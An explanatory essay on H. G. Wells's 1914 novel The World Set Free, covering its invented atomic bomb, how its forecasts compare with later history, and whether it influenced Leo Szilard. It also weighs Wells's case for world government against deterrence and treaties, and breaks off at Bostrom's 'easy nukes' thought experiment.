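# H. G. Wells's The World Set Free (1914): atomic bombs and the government of dangerous technology

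## What does the novel describe, and how much of it came true?

*The World Set Free* (1914) is a novel by the English writer H. G. Wells about the release of atomic energy, the unemployment and war that follow it, and the world government that the survivors set up. It used the phrase "atomic bombs" thirty-one years before the first nuclear explosion.

Wells (1866–1946) studied biology in London under T. H. Huxley, a leading defender of Darwin, and made his name with *The Time Machine* in 1895. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wells, H G* ranks him as the most important science fiction writer of the nineteenth century in both Britain and America. By 1913 he was at least as famous for his forecasts and plans for reorganising society as for his fiction, and the new novel drew on both lines of work. The University of Illinois Library holds the handwritten manuscript, which it dates to about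 1913. The American magazine *Century* ran the story in three parts from January to March 1914, with a different ending. Macmillan in London and E. P. Dutton in New York published the book the same year, months before the First World War began.

The novel is written as a history. Its narrator lives under the world state and looks back on the years before it, drawing on a scientist's diary and the memoirs of a young officer named Frederick Barnet.

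### The science Wells borrowed

Wells dedicated the novel to *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), a popular science book by Frederick Soddy, a chemist at Glasgow, and acknowledged that long passages of his story drew on its eleventh chapter. In papers of 1902 and 1903, Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford had explained that radioactivity occurs when an atom of an unstable element, such as uranium or radium, breaks up spontaneously, throws out a particle and some energy, and becomes an atom of a different element. Nobody can predict when a given atom will break up, but every atom of the same kind has the same fixed chance of doing so in any given second. Half of a large collection therefore decays in one half-life, half of the remainder in the next, and so on. Uranium's half-life is about 4.5 billion years and radium's is about 1,600 years. In Wells's day nobody knew how to speed up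 the process.

The total energy in uranium excited Soddy. He showed his audience a bottle containing about a pound of uranium oxide, worth roughly £1, and told them that it held as much energy as some nine hundred tons of coal. The energy was useless because it would take billions of years to come out. He thought that anyone who learned to speed up the decay would begin a new civilisation, as the first people to kindle fire had done.

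Wells gives this lecture, often nearly word for word, to a fictional Edinburgh professor named Rufus, including the bottle, the price and the comparison with fire. Soddy had speculated about a forgotten race that mastered the atom long ago and could transform deserts, thaw the poles and make the whole earth a Garden of Eden, but then lost everything through a single mistake. Wells's one important change is to have Rufus place this Eden in the future and leave out the mistake, which Wells restores in the rest of the novel.

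### Holsten's discovery

In the novel, a chemist named Holsten finds a way to speed up radioactive decay in 1933. He makes a speck of bismuth explode into a radioactive gas, which decays over seven days into gold. The explosion blisters his chest and injures his finger. He spends the next day wandering about London in dread, and tries to explain the discovery to an old schoolfellow, who is busy shouting at his dog. In his diary he compares himself to an imbecile who has given a crèche a box of loaded revolvers. That night he wonders whether he should publish at all, or whether a secret association of wise men should look after the work and hand it down until the world is ready for it.

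Holsten publishes his discovery and gives two reasons in his diary. The first is that he cannot foresee the consequences and is only "a little instrument in the armoury of Change". The second is that if he burned his papers, someone else would be doing the same work within twenty years.

Holsten's argument that someone else would make the discovery is weaker than he thinks. He accepts that his silence might delay it by as much as twenty years, and the delay would be useless only if nobody used it. The plot suggests that nobody would. Technical difficulties hold up any practical use of his discovery until 1953, so the world gets its twenty years anyway. The discovery is public throughout, but the newspapers write mainly about the gold, and no government tries to work out what abundant cheap energy will do. Wells never has Holsten argue that these people would have wasted a delay, though that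 is a better argument than the one in his diary. The novel can't establish whether real governments would be as idle, because Wells could make his fictional ones behave as he liked.

### The collapse before the war

The first atomic engine goes into power stations in 1953, and within about a year atomic machinery is replacing the old kind all over the world. One model runs a car thirty-seven miles for a penny and adds less than ten pounds to the car's weight. Companies that hold the patents pay dividends of five or six hundred per cent.

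Everything that the engines replace loses its value. Coal mines face closure, and nobody will buy oil investments. Cheap transport brings down the high price of city land. The engines produce gold as waste, so gold loses value too, which damages the banks' credit. In 1955 the American suicide rate reaches four times its previous record. A London stockbroker runs into Threadneedle Street tearing off his clothes and shouting that everything is going to be scrapped. Much later in the book, the narrator mentions that half of the industrial class was out of work before the war began.

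Barnet loses his family's money in the crash and ends up hungry in Leicester Square, beside a building site where steelworkers are on strike against an atomic riveter that would halve their numbers. From a footbridge he watches a silent march of the unemployed. The narrator says machines have "scrapped" these men as earlier machines scrapped horses. Barnet decides that the marchers believe somebody cleverer and more powerful must have seen this coming. He thinks they are really appealing to that person to do something, rather than asking for work or charity, and he realises that no such person exists.

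Wells blames this on government by lawyers, who react to events and never plan for them. In a scene set in 1956, the companies fight over royalties in a London courtroom, and the judge tells Holsten, who made the industry possible, not to quibble.

War comes two summers later. A preface that Wells added in 1921 puts it in 1956, but the dates inside the story point to July 1958. Wells was careless with years, and also has France producing thirty thousand atomic aeroplanes in 1943, a decade before the engine exists. The Central European powers attack a Slav Confederacy, and France and Britain join the Slavs. On the night of 2 July, Central European aircraft bomb the Allied headquarters in Paris and kill the commanding marshal. The young head of the French scientific corps laughs at the news and flies to Berlin before dawn with one companion and three atomic bombs. They drop two on the imperial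 headquarters, and the third explodes in the aeroplane. About two weeks later, Central European bombers break the Dutch dykes. Barnet survives the flood on a barge and sees the bombs still burning in the distance.

After that the powers go to war in a panic, each hoping to use its bombs first. China and Japan destroy Moscow, the United States attacks Japan, and Delhi burns in a revolt. By the spring of 1959, fires that nobody can put out are burning in nearly two hundred places, including most of the world's capitals. The surviving rulers agree to meet at Brissago in Switzerland.

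### How the atomic bomb works

Wells's bomb is a black ball two feet across, made almost entirely of Carolinum, an invented radioactive element. A second invented substance, the inducive, coats the Carolinum, and an airtight case encloses both. The bomb has handles, with a small celluloid stud between them.

The bomb-thrower bites off the stud and heaves the ball over the side. Air oxidises the inducive and makes it active, which starts decay in the outermost layer of Carolinum. That decay releases fresh inducive, which starts the next layer, and within a few minutes the whole ball is decaying. By then it has landed as a mostly solid lump wrapped in flame. It melts down through soil and rock and turns into something like a small volcano, which throws out steam, mud and burning fragments of Carolinum for weeks, months or years.

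In Wells's design, decay spreads through the ball in minutes, but the energy comes out at the pace of Carolinum's half-life, which Wells calls its "half period" and sets at seventeen days. That is why he calls the weapon a continuing explosive. In a real nuclear weapon, as the physics blog Skulls in the Stars explains in *H.G. Wells’ The World Set Free (1914)*, a smaller explosion squeezes the material until each nucleus that breaks up triggers others, and the energy comes out practically at once. This chain reaction is over in less than a millionth of a second. Wells's bomb resembles it in that decay produces the trigger for more decay, but the bomb releases its energy far more slowly.

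Simple arithmetic contradicts some of the novel's details. A ball two feet across would weigh about 120 kilograms if Carolinum were as dense as water, and more than two tonnes if it were as dense as uranium, yet the thrower lifts it with both hands in a moving aeroplane. Carolinum's seventeen-day half-life is a more serious problem. The narrator, writing after 1970, reports that the explosions of the 1950s are still going on, feebly, and that Carolinum is never entirely exhausted. But after one year, a substance with that half-life would release energy at about a three-millionth of its initial rate. If its atoms weighed about as much as uranium's, forty kilograms of it would be down to the last atom in a little over four years.

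### How much energy is in the bottle?

Rufus tells his audience that the fourteen ounces of uranium in his bottle contain at least as much energy as 160 tons of coal. A calculation with modern values shows that this was a good estimate.

- **Coal.** A kilogram of coal gives about 30 million joules, so 160 tons give about 5 × 10¹² joules.
- **Natural decay.** Fourteen ounces is 0.4 kilograms, or about 10²⁴ atoms of uranium. Each atom releases some 8 × 10⁻¹² joules on its way to becoming lead, which makes 8 × 10¹² joules for the bottle.
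- **Fission.** Splitting a uranium atom in two releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. If every atom in the bottle split, the total would be about 3 × 10¹³ joules, or nearly 8 kilotons of TNT. That is roughly half the yield of the Hiroshima weapon.

So Rufus's figure was about two-fifths too low for decay, the only process he knew of, since fission was not discovered until December 1938. Soddy's nine hundred tons was more than three times too high. He seems to have lowered his estimate over the next few years. In a 1912 article, available on Clio-online, he wrote that one ton of uranium or thorium could replace a million tons of coal, less than half the ratio he had used in 1909. The Online Books Page's *More about Frederick Soddy* also lists a 1912 edition of *The Interpretation of Radium*, so Wells may have copied a later, lower number.

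Wells had the quantity of energy about right, but his bomb would release it too slowly to flatten a city. Suppose the bomb weighed, say, forty kilograms, which a man could lift, and Carolinum held the same energy per kilogram as decaying uranium. The bomb would then contain the energy of about 200 kilotons of TNT, more than ten times the Hiroshima yield. With a half-life of seventeen days, it would start by releasing that energy at about 400 megawatts, the heat output of a small power station. In the novel, Professor Rufus says in a lecture that if he could release the energy in the bottle in one instant, it would blow the hall and everyone in it to fragments. That is a fair description of a nuclear weapon, but the bomb Wells put in the aeroplane releases its energy gradually.

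### Hits and misses

| In the novel | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A small bottle of uranium holds the energy of 160 tons of coal | About 270 tons by decay, about 1,000 by fission | Hit |
| Holsten induces radioactivity in 1933 | Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced that they had done so in early 1934 | Hit |
| Aircraft burn capital cities | Bombers burned large parts of London, Berlin and Tokyo between 1940 and 1945, with ordinary bombs | Hit |
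| Bombed ground stays dangerous for generations | True of some test sites, false of Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Half a hit |
| Atomic power stations open in 1953 and the bombs come later | The first nuclear weapons came in 1945, and a Soviet reactor first fed a public grid in 1954 | Right date, wrong order |
| A bomb goes on exploding for weeks or longer | A nuclear weapon releases its energy in under a millionth of a second | Miss |
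| A crewman bites the fuse and drops the bomb by hand | Bomb bays, then missiles | Miss |
| Small bands of adventurers have the simple apparatus they need to make bombs | Only states have managed it, with very large industrial plants | Miss |
| Engines turn bismuth and lead into gold | Reactors leave radioactive waste | Miss |
| Cheap atomic power ruins coal and oil | Coal and oil still supply more than half of the world's energy | Miss |

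Wells deserves less credit for several of the hits than the table suggests. The energy figure was Soddy's discovery, which Wells accepted. Bombing from the air was hardly a guess by 1913, because Italian airmen had thrown small bombs by hand in Libya two years before, and Wells had already described airships bombing New York in *The War in the Air* (1908). Holsten's discovery matches the Joliot-Curies' only in date and name. They fired alpha particles at aluminium foil and found that the foil kept giving off radiation after they removed the source, because they had made new radioactive atoms. Their experiment used far more energy than it released, whereas Holsten's speck of bismuth blows up in his face. Nothing in the novel explains why Wells chose 1933, and the matching date is probably just luck.

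The novel's flooding of Holland has a closer parallel in October 1944, when British bombers broke the sea dyke of Walcheren, the island Wells names as one end of the Dutch sea defences, and flooded the farmland behind it.

Wells was only partly right that atomic bombs make an area uninhabitable, so Skulls in the Stars is too generous in crediting him with stumbling on the truth. The weapons of 1945 burst high in the air and left little fallout, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki are large, busy cities today. Explosions near the ground can leave lasting contamination, as at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, where the United States tested weapons until 1958 and which still has no permanent population. The danger there comes from residues such as caesium-137, which has a half-life of thirty years, and not from fuel that is still exploding, as it is in the novel.

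Wells's wrong prediction that atomic bombs would be easy to make matters most to the story. Once the war has started, every fanatic and bandit can make them, so no peace between governments can stop the bombing. Real weapons need either enriched uranium or plutonium, and in the 1940s the American project to make them employed more than a hundred thousand people. This expense also helps explain why bombs came before power stations, the reverse of the order in the novel. A government at war was willing to pay for a weapon on that scale, and the power stations followed from its work.

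In the 1921 preface, Wells wrote that "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits". He was thinking mostly of the First World War. He counted as hits the alliance of the Central Empires, the opening campaign through the Low Countries, the dispatch of a British expeditionary force, and the absence of any new Napoleon. He still thought atomic energy belonged to the distant future, and remarked that 1956, or even 2056, might be none too late for it. A reviewer in The Spectator (1920) had similarly hoped to see some use of it within the next century. Wells called himself "rather a slow prophet", and on atomic energy he was, since the first controlled chain reaction ran in Chicago in December 1942.

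## Did the novel lead Leo Szilard to the nuclear chain reaction?

Leo Szilard (1898–1964), a Hungarian physicist who helped build the Chicago reactor, read *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. A year later, while crossing a street in London, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard said he had read the book as fiction and it had not made him wonder whether such things could happen, though popular accounts often say it led him to the idea. He did credit Wells with showing him what the chain reaction would mean, after he had thought of it.

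Almost all the evidence is Szilard's own memory. *Reminiscences* (Szilard 1968) tells the story from tapes his wife recorded around 1960, and *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts* (1978) reprints it. He had given a shorter version in a 1946 lecture. By then Hiroshima had made the novel look far more impressive than it could have in 1932. Only one known document from the time, a letter of March 1934, connects him with the book.

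### From Berlin to the Einstein letter

Szilard left Germany around the end of March 1933, two months after Hitler took office. He settled in London, helped find posts for scholars whom German universities had dismissed, and thought about giving up physics for biology.

On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, addressed the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. According to the summary in *Nature*, he warned those hoping for power from the transmutation of atoms that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". Szilard read about the speech in the newspapers and brooded on it as he walked around London. He stopped at a red light on Southampton Row, and as he crossed, it occurred to him that if some element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction.

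Richard Rhodes dates this to 12 September in *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). But Szilard (1946), in *Creative Intelligence and Society*, put it in October, a week or two after the meeting, so the exact day is uncertain.

Szilard began filing British patent applications on 12 March 1934, and they led to two patents. One covered making radioactive elements with neutrons, and he let the Patent Office publish it in 1935. The other covered the chain reaction. He gave that one to the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, because under British law a patent could be kept secret only if the government owned it. It stayed secret from 1936 until 1949.

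For four years Szilard failed to find an element that would sustain a chain reaction. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same week in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium splits when it absorbs neutrons, according to *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974) by Szilard's later colleague Anderson. Szilard heard the news in January from the physicist Eugene Wigner, and on 26 January he telegraphed the Admiralty to keep the patent after all.

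He now tried to persuade physicists in the United States, Britain and France to keep quiet about chain reactions. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris with the same request. On 3 March, using a gram of radium rented with a borrowed $2,000, Szilard and Walter Zinn found that splitting uranium does give off neutrons. The two Columbia teams sent their results to a journal with a request to delay publication. Joliot-Curie's team published in *Nature* on 18 March, and the head of physics at Columbia then decided that the Columbia teams should publish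 too.

In July Szilard began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He and Wigner drove out to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible, but he grasped the idea quickly and agreed to write to a Belgian minister. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, told Szilard that the letter should go to President Roosevelt instead. Szilard drafted a short version and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939.

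Ahmed's *Was HG Wells the first to think of the atom bomb?* (BBC) goes straight from this letter to the birth of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues that the letter probably had little effect on when the bomb was built. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which promised $6,000 for experiments. After that, by Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran any experiments aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium until the spring of 1940. The push for a bomb came from British scientists, who persuaded American officials in 1941 that one was feasible. So even if Wells had inspired everything Szilard did, it would not follow that Wells had inspired the bomb.

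### Eighty-one doublings

A neutron is a particle with no electric charge, found in nearly every atomic nucleus. When a neutron enters a nucleus of uranium-235, a form that makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, the nucleus usually splits and releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed without splitting another nucleus. If two neutrons from each fission split other nuclei, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight, and to 2ⁿ after *n* doublings.

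A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms, and 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴. So roughly 81 doublings are enough to reach every atom. In a bomb each doubling takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, which makes the whole process last a little under a microsecond. It would release as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, and 99 per cent of that would come in the last seven doublings. (A real bomb blows itself apart before all of its uranium can split.)

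A fully active lump of Carolinum, which has a half-life of seventeen days, would release less than a trillionth of its energy in the same microsecond.

The Technium, a technology blog, overstates the resemblance when it describes the novel's bomb as based on a nuclear chain reaction. The inducive renews itself, as neutrons do, but it only makes an atom of Carolinum unstable, and the atom then decays at its own rate. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus immediately, so each new generation of neutrons speeds up the release of energy.

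The novel also has no equivalent of critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going. A small lump of uranium has a lot of surface for its volume, so too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. If a lump that is only just big enough breaks into pieces, the reaction stops. In the novel, fragments of Carolinum fly out of the crater and every one keeps burning.

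### Where Szilard got the physics

James Chadwick discovered the neutron at Cambridge only in 1932, so Szilard could not have found it in the novel. Szilard explained in his 1946 lecture why the discovery mattered. Until then, physicists had been breaking up nuclei with alpha particles, which carry a positive charge. An alpha particle loses energy by knocking electrons off the atoms it passes, and thousands stopped for every one that hit a nucleus, so the method could never produce more energy than it used. Rutherford had good reason to be dismissive if this was what he had in mind. But a neutron has no charge, so it need not stop until it meets a nucleus it can react with. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, also names Chadwick's discovery as the prompt for Szilard's idea.

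At most, Wells could have given Szilard the general idea of a reaction that produces more of what triggers it. Szilard never credits him with that, and he had a closer model in chemistry, where the term "chain reaction" was already familiar. Hydrogen and chlorine, for instance, react this way.

In 1934 Szilard knew that a chain reaction would need a critical mass, but he had no element that would sustain one. His favourite candidate was beryllium. According to the published figures, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to break into two helium nuclei and a neutron with energy left over, and he thought a passing neutron might trigger this. The figures were wrong because they relied on a mismeasured mass for helium, and beryllium is stable. His first application also mentioned uranium and thorium as elements that might break up and release energy. He had no experiment to support this, however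 brilliant it looks now, and he later said that he'd had no conception of a nucleus splitting into two large pieces.

Wellerstein calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks physicists were reasonable to ignore him. The secret patent relied partly on clusters of two or four neutrons that nobody had shown to exist, and some of its proposed reactions would not have released any energy. Szilard's remaining plan was to test all ninety-two elements one by one. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist and the leader of the Zionist movement, tried and failed to raise the £2,000 this would cost. Szilard joked in 1946 that between 1935 and 1938 he had become an expert, "a man who knows what cannot be done".

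The discovery of fission supplied what Szilard had been missing, but it also made his head start less important. Within weeks, Fermi and the Paris team independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction, and nobody has suggested that they needed Wells's novel to do so.

### Did the book turn him to nuclear energy?

The Nuclear Museum credits the novel with leading Szilard to the chain reaction, writing that it "triggered a fascination with atomic energy". Anderson, who worked beside Szilard at Columbia, writes that the "simple, albeit incomplete, answer" to what prepared Szilard to invent the chain reaction is that he had read Wells.

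Szilard himself gave the novel much less credit. He says on the tapes that the book made "a very great impression" on him, but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction". In the 1946 lecture he had said that in 1932 he did not think it had much to do with reality. In *England 1933* (1967), a typescript of notes he made in 1960 for a memoir, he wrote that it had not occurred to him that he was reading a prophecy that might come true. His memory was not perfect. The same notes give 1933 as the year the novel was published, and on the tapes he places Brissago in Italy. Still, he gave the same account three times over about fourteen years. His denial is also easier to believe because he enjoyed the Wells connection, brought it up often, and would have had a better story if the book had inspired him.

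The bookseller Ptak quotes a review in which the critic P. D. Smith writes that Szilard regarded the match between the novel and his own life as prophetic. In the novel, Holsten makes his discovery in Bloomsbury in 1933, and Southampton Row runs through Bloomsbury. But Szilard can only have come to see the match as prophetic afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that the novel did influence Szilard. He brings it up on the tapes to explain why he did not leave physics for biology, which would be an odd place to mention a book that had no effect on him. He then says that he wasn't thinking about it any more "until" he was in London at the time of Rutherford's speech. Perhaps the speech reminded him of the novel, and remembering Holsten made him readier to doubt Rutherford. But when he gives his reasons for staying in physics, he cites the chain reaction and the Joliot-Curies' discovery of artificial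 radioactivity, and doesn't mention Wells.

Szilard discussed leaving the Earth with Otto Mandl, an Austrian timber merchant who had acquired the right to publish Wells in German, in Berlin in 1932. Mandl argued that people need danger and heroism, and that only a great enterprise to leave the Earth could satisfy that need without war. Szilard answered that if he ever came to agree, he would probably go into nuclear physics, since nothing else could provide the energy. Mandl's widow, the pianist Lili Kraus, later confirmed this part of the tape. Szilard may have had the novel in mind when he answered, as he read it that same year, but he doesn't say so. A more colourful story wrongly credits Wells with urging Szilard, when they met in 1929, to find a source of energy that could carry humanity to the stars. Szilard did go to London that year to meet Wells, but Rhodes writes in *Moonshine*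 that Szilard wanted to bid for the Central European rights to Wells's books, and that nothing further came of the meeting at the time.

The letter survives in Szilard's correspondence file with the General Electric Company (1934), a British manufacturer. On 17 March, five days after his first patent application, he sent a copy of the novel to the company's chairman, Sir Hugo Hirst, who was on holiday in Cannes. He recommended the first three paragraphs of the chapter that opens with Holsten's discovery and warned that the rest of the book was "rather boring". "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, borrowing Rutherford's word. But he suspected that the novelist's forecast of the industrial uses of the new physics might prove more accurate than the scientists'.

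This proves that Szilard connected the novel with his work by March 1934, but not that the novel had prompted the idea six months earlier. The Joliot-Curies had announced artificial radioactivity only weeks before the letter, and Szilard could easily have gone back to a half-forgotten book because the discovery matched Wells's date of 1933. He was also trying to raise money, and a famous author's name was good advertising. But that July the company turned down his proposal for making artificial substitutes for radium as neither new nor practical. Szilard replied that its estimate of the yield was wrong by a factor of at least ten million.

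### Did it make him secretive?

The case for Wells's influence is strongest for Szilard's decision to keep the chain-reaction patent secret, because Szilard makes it himself. He says on the tapes that he did not want the patent to become public because he understood what it would mean, and "I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells". Szilard did roughly what Holsten only considers in the novel, which is to keep his discovery secret.

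But this is a single remark, made about a quarter of a century later. When the chemist Samuel Glasstone asked about the patent in 1957, Szilard gave a reason that did not involve Wells: he had been convinced that a chain reaction could "set up violent explosions". The two explanations are compatible, since he could have learned from physics that there would be an explosion and from the novel what such explosions would do to cities. Yet he recalled that when he heard about fission in January 1939, everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". Presumably it had seemed less real in 1934. His letter to Hirst doesn't mention bombs, and the parts of the novel that he called boring include the whole atomic war. This is only weak evidence, because he was trying to raise money from an industrialist and would not have dwelt on the destruction of Paris.

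Ahmed embellishes the story by saying that Szilard felt great fear for London as he crossed the street. The remark she quotes in support is about the patent, which he filed the following spring. Szilard doesn't describe any fear at the traffic light. He writes in *England 1933* that he realized there and then that atomic bombs might be possible, but he doesn't mention this in the lecture or the tapes.

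Wellerstein thinks Szilard also wanted the patent kept secret to interest the British authorities, because military and technical staff would then have to read the idea closely. Szilard still discussed chain reactions with the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, and with Weizmann, and was disappointed when the physicists showed no enthusiasm.

By 1939 Szilard wanted secrecy mainly because of Germany. In his notes for the memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967), he remembers reacting to fission with "H.G. Wells, here we come!" He then wanted Britain, France and the United States to share the secret among themselves, in case the Germans built a bomb first and used it in the coming war. That plan owes little to the novel. Holsten dreams of a brotherhood of wise men who would keep the discovery from every government, whereas Szilard wanted to keep it from one government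 and had already given his patent to another country's navy. As a Jewish refugee who had lived in Berlin with two packed suitcases in his room, he had reason enough, without the novel, to fear what Hitler might do with a new explosive.

Wells probably made the danger more vivid to Szilard, and perhaps made him take it seriously sooner. Even without the book, though, Szilard probably would not have published everything. His campaign for secrecy eventually had some effect. In the spring of 1940 Columbia withheld Fermi's measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, a figure that anyone planning a reactor would want. Szilard dates the start of real secrecy from then. Wellerstein considers the campaign more important than either the patent or the Einstein letter because it led physicists to set up their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds.

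### Churchill's orange

In a 1924 article called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill wondered whether a bomb "no bigger than an orange" might one day have the force of a thousand tons of cordite and destroy a township at a stroke. Churchill knew Wells and claimed to have read all of Wells's novels twice. Ahmed reports that Graham Farmelo, who wrote *Churchill's Bomb*, traces the image directly to *The World Set Free*.

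He may well be right, but the resemblance is loose. Wells's bomb is two feet across and burns for weeks, while Churchill's is small and explodes all at once, which is closer to a real atomic bomb. A better match is the narrator's remark that before the last war a man could carry enough energy in a handbag to wreck half a city. Churchill could also have picked up the idea from Soddy or from any newspaper article about radium.

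## Does the novel make a good case for world government?

Wells believed that atomic weapons left humanity with a choice between world government and ruin. His case would be strong if small groups could make the bomb as easily as they do in the novel. Real nuclear weapons are much harder to make, and separate states have so far gone more than eighty years without a nuclear war.

### The argument

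The narrator and the characters give the argument in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Science keeps increasing the power to destroy, while the ability to escape does not grow at all.
2. In time this power reaches small groups as well as governments.
3. Separate states mean the threat of war, and that threat makes each of them pile up more bombs.
4. So only a single government over the whole world can make people safe.

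The conclusion also requires the premise that no agreement between separate states would be enough. In the novel, Firmin, a former professor of world politics, is secretary to the young English king, Egbert. He suggests "a sort of Hague Court with extended powers", which would leave nations their independence. The king shouts "Bang!" and tells him that a Japanese aeroplane nearly bombed San Francisco the day before. That is a good reason not to haggle in the middle of an atomic war, but it doesn't show that a court or a body of inspectors could never work.

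Wells also had an argument that did not depend on the bombs. In the novel's fourth chapter, *The New Phase*, the narrator says that the bombs only dramatised an existing problem, because industry and transport had already outgrown small communities. That may be a reason for countries to plan together, but it is a much weaker reason for them to abolish themselves.

### The conference at Brissago

The world state begins with Leblanc, the French ambassador in Washington, who is certain that only a single world government can end war. He starts his campaign as soon as Paris and Berlin are burning, and the American president's backing gets him a hearing in Europe. People are amused by him in 1958, but by the following spring, when nearly two hundred places are burning, they want to know exactly what he proposes. In June he gathers ninety-three people in a mountain meadow above Brissago, including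 nine monarchs, four presidents and the elderly Holsten.

King Egbert walks up the mountain with Firmin, intending to give up his crown before anyone can start bargaining. Firmin asks what government there will be if every ruler abdicates, and Egbert says the conference will be the government. When Firmin asks about elections and the consent of the governed, Egbert replies that the governed "will show their consent by silence", and that if any effective opposition appears, the new government will ask it to come in and help.

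Everything happens as Egbert predicts. The rulers resign their powers and proclaim the world state by wireless. He then sets out to get hold of every atom of Carolinum and all the plant for making it. At dinner that evening, the American president sits opposite a Japanese delegate, a day after the near miss at San Francisco. The main disagreement is over whether to start a new calendar.

Wells tries to make this believable by insisting that the delegates are ordinary people. Many have lost their capitals, all are frightened, and Leblanc has spent months trying to persuade them. Fear might well bring such people to a conference, but it is harder to believe that none of them would ask for a guarantee before disarming, when some of their countries were bombing each other that week.

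### How the council finds the bombs

*The New Phase* spends only half a sentence on the council's hardest task, securing the existing bombs and the apparatus for making Carolinum. The narrator says the council could then turn to food and housing. Yet only weeks earlier, adventurers and fanatics everywhere had that apparatus. The narrator attributes the council's success to the world having lost the will to fight. One band of patriots does seize an arsenal near Osaka, but their own countrymen defeat them.

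Wells describes only one search in detail. Ferdinand Charles, the king of the Balkans, pretends to submit to the council while hiding atomic bombs in a pit under a barn. In July he sends an aeroplane to drop three of them on Brissago. Leblanc has announced that he is disbanding the council's guard aircraft, but he has secretly doubled them, and they shoot the aeroplane down. Nothing on the machine or the two dead men shows where they came from.

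Egbert then visits Ferdinand Charles and cheerfully tells him that a search will begin in two days and cover only the capital. That night Ferdinand Charles slips out to move his bombs, and the council's aircraft follow him with searchlights. The council's men kill him, his chief minister and three servants in the barn, shooting one servant as he holds up his hands.

The council rules the world and controls the air, but it finds these bombs only because the king who hid them panics. If he had followed his minister's advice to leave them where they were, a search of the capital would have missed them. Looking at the bodies, Egbert wonders whether there are any more. Firmin asks if he means bombs, and Egbert says he means such kings. Firmin's question is the better one, because abolishing states would make it easier to send searchers anywhere, but they would still have to find every hidden weapon.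 That is also the main difficulty for inspectors under a treaty.

### Deterrence and treaties

The first premise holds up well for nuclear weapons, since no country can reliably stop a large missile attack. But a country may still be able to deter one. Deterrence works best when each side has a secure second strike, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Neither side then gains by shooting first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), reports that many strategists think the United States and the Soviet Union reached this position by the mid-1960s, helped by missile submarines that neither could expect to find and sink in time.

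Retaliation works in the novel. The French bomb Berlin within hours of the attack on Paris. If the Central European commanders had expected this, they might have left Paris alone, but no one in the novel considers it beforehand. The other powers rush to use their bombs first out of fear, which was reasonable for the early years of nuclear weapons. Bostrom notes that before the mid-1960s American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis.

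The third premise is half right. Rivalry did produce more bombs, and the world's stock peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. It has since fallen to about 12,000, partly through treaties between governments that remained rivals. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nearly all the others have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire them, and they let international inspectors check their nuclear material. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

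These arrangements have large gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, North Korea withdrew from it, and the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Even so, sovereign states have managed far more than Egbert thought possible.

### How much of this was luck?

A defender of Wells can reply that the world has been lucky. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Some of the scholars Bostrom cites think the superpowers avoided nuclear war only through a good deal of luck.

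The years since 1945 without a nuclear war prove little about how low the risk is. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* in every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear war is about 44 per cent, so that outcome is unsurprising. The same risk would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years. The record does count against much higher figures, because at 5 per cent a year the chance of getting this far would be less than 2 per cent.

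The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar point to the House of Lords in 1945, in a speech quoted in the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He said that "It is not enough to make war rare". If the yearly risk of war stays fixed, however small it is, war will eventually happen. This is the best argument for Wells's view that deterrence and treaties can't be a permanent answer. But a world state would have a yearly risk of its own, because it could break apart in a civil war, as the United States did in 1861. Wells would have to show that this risk is smaller, and the novel only reports that separatism never revived.

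### Easy nukes

The second premise, that small groups will get the bomb, matters most. Bostrom has a thought experiment in which this premise is true and the rest of history is unchanged. In it, Szilard realises in 1933 that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

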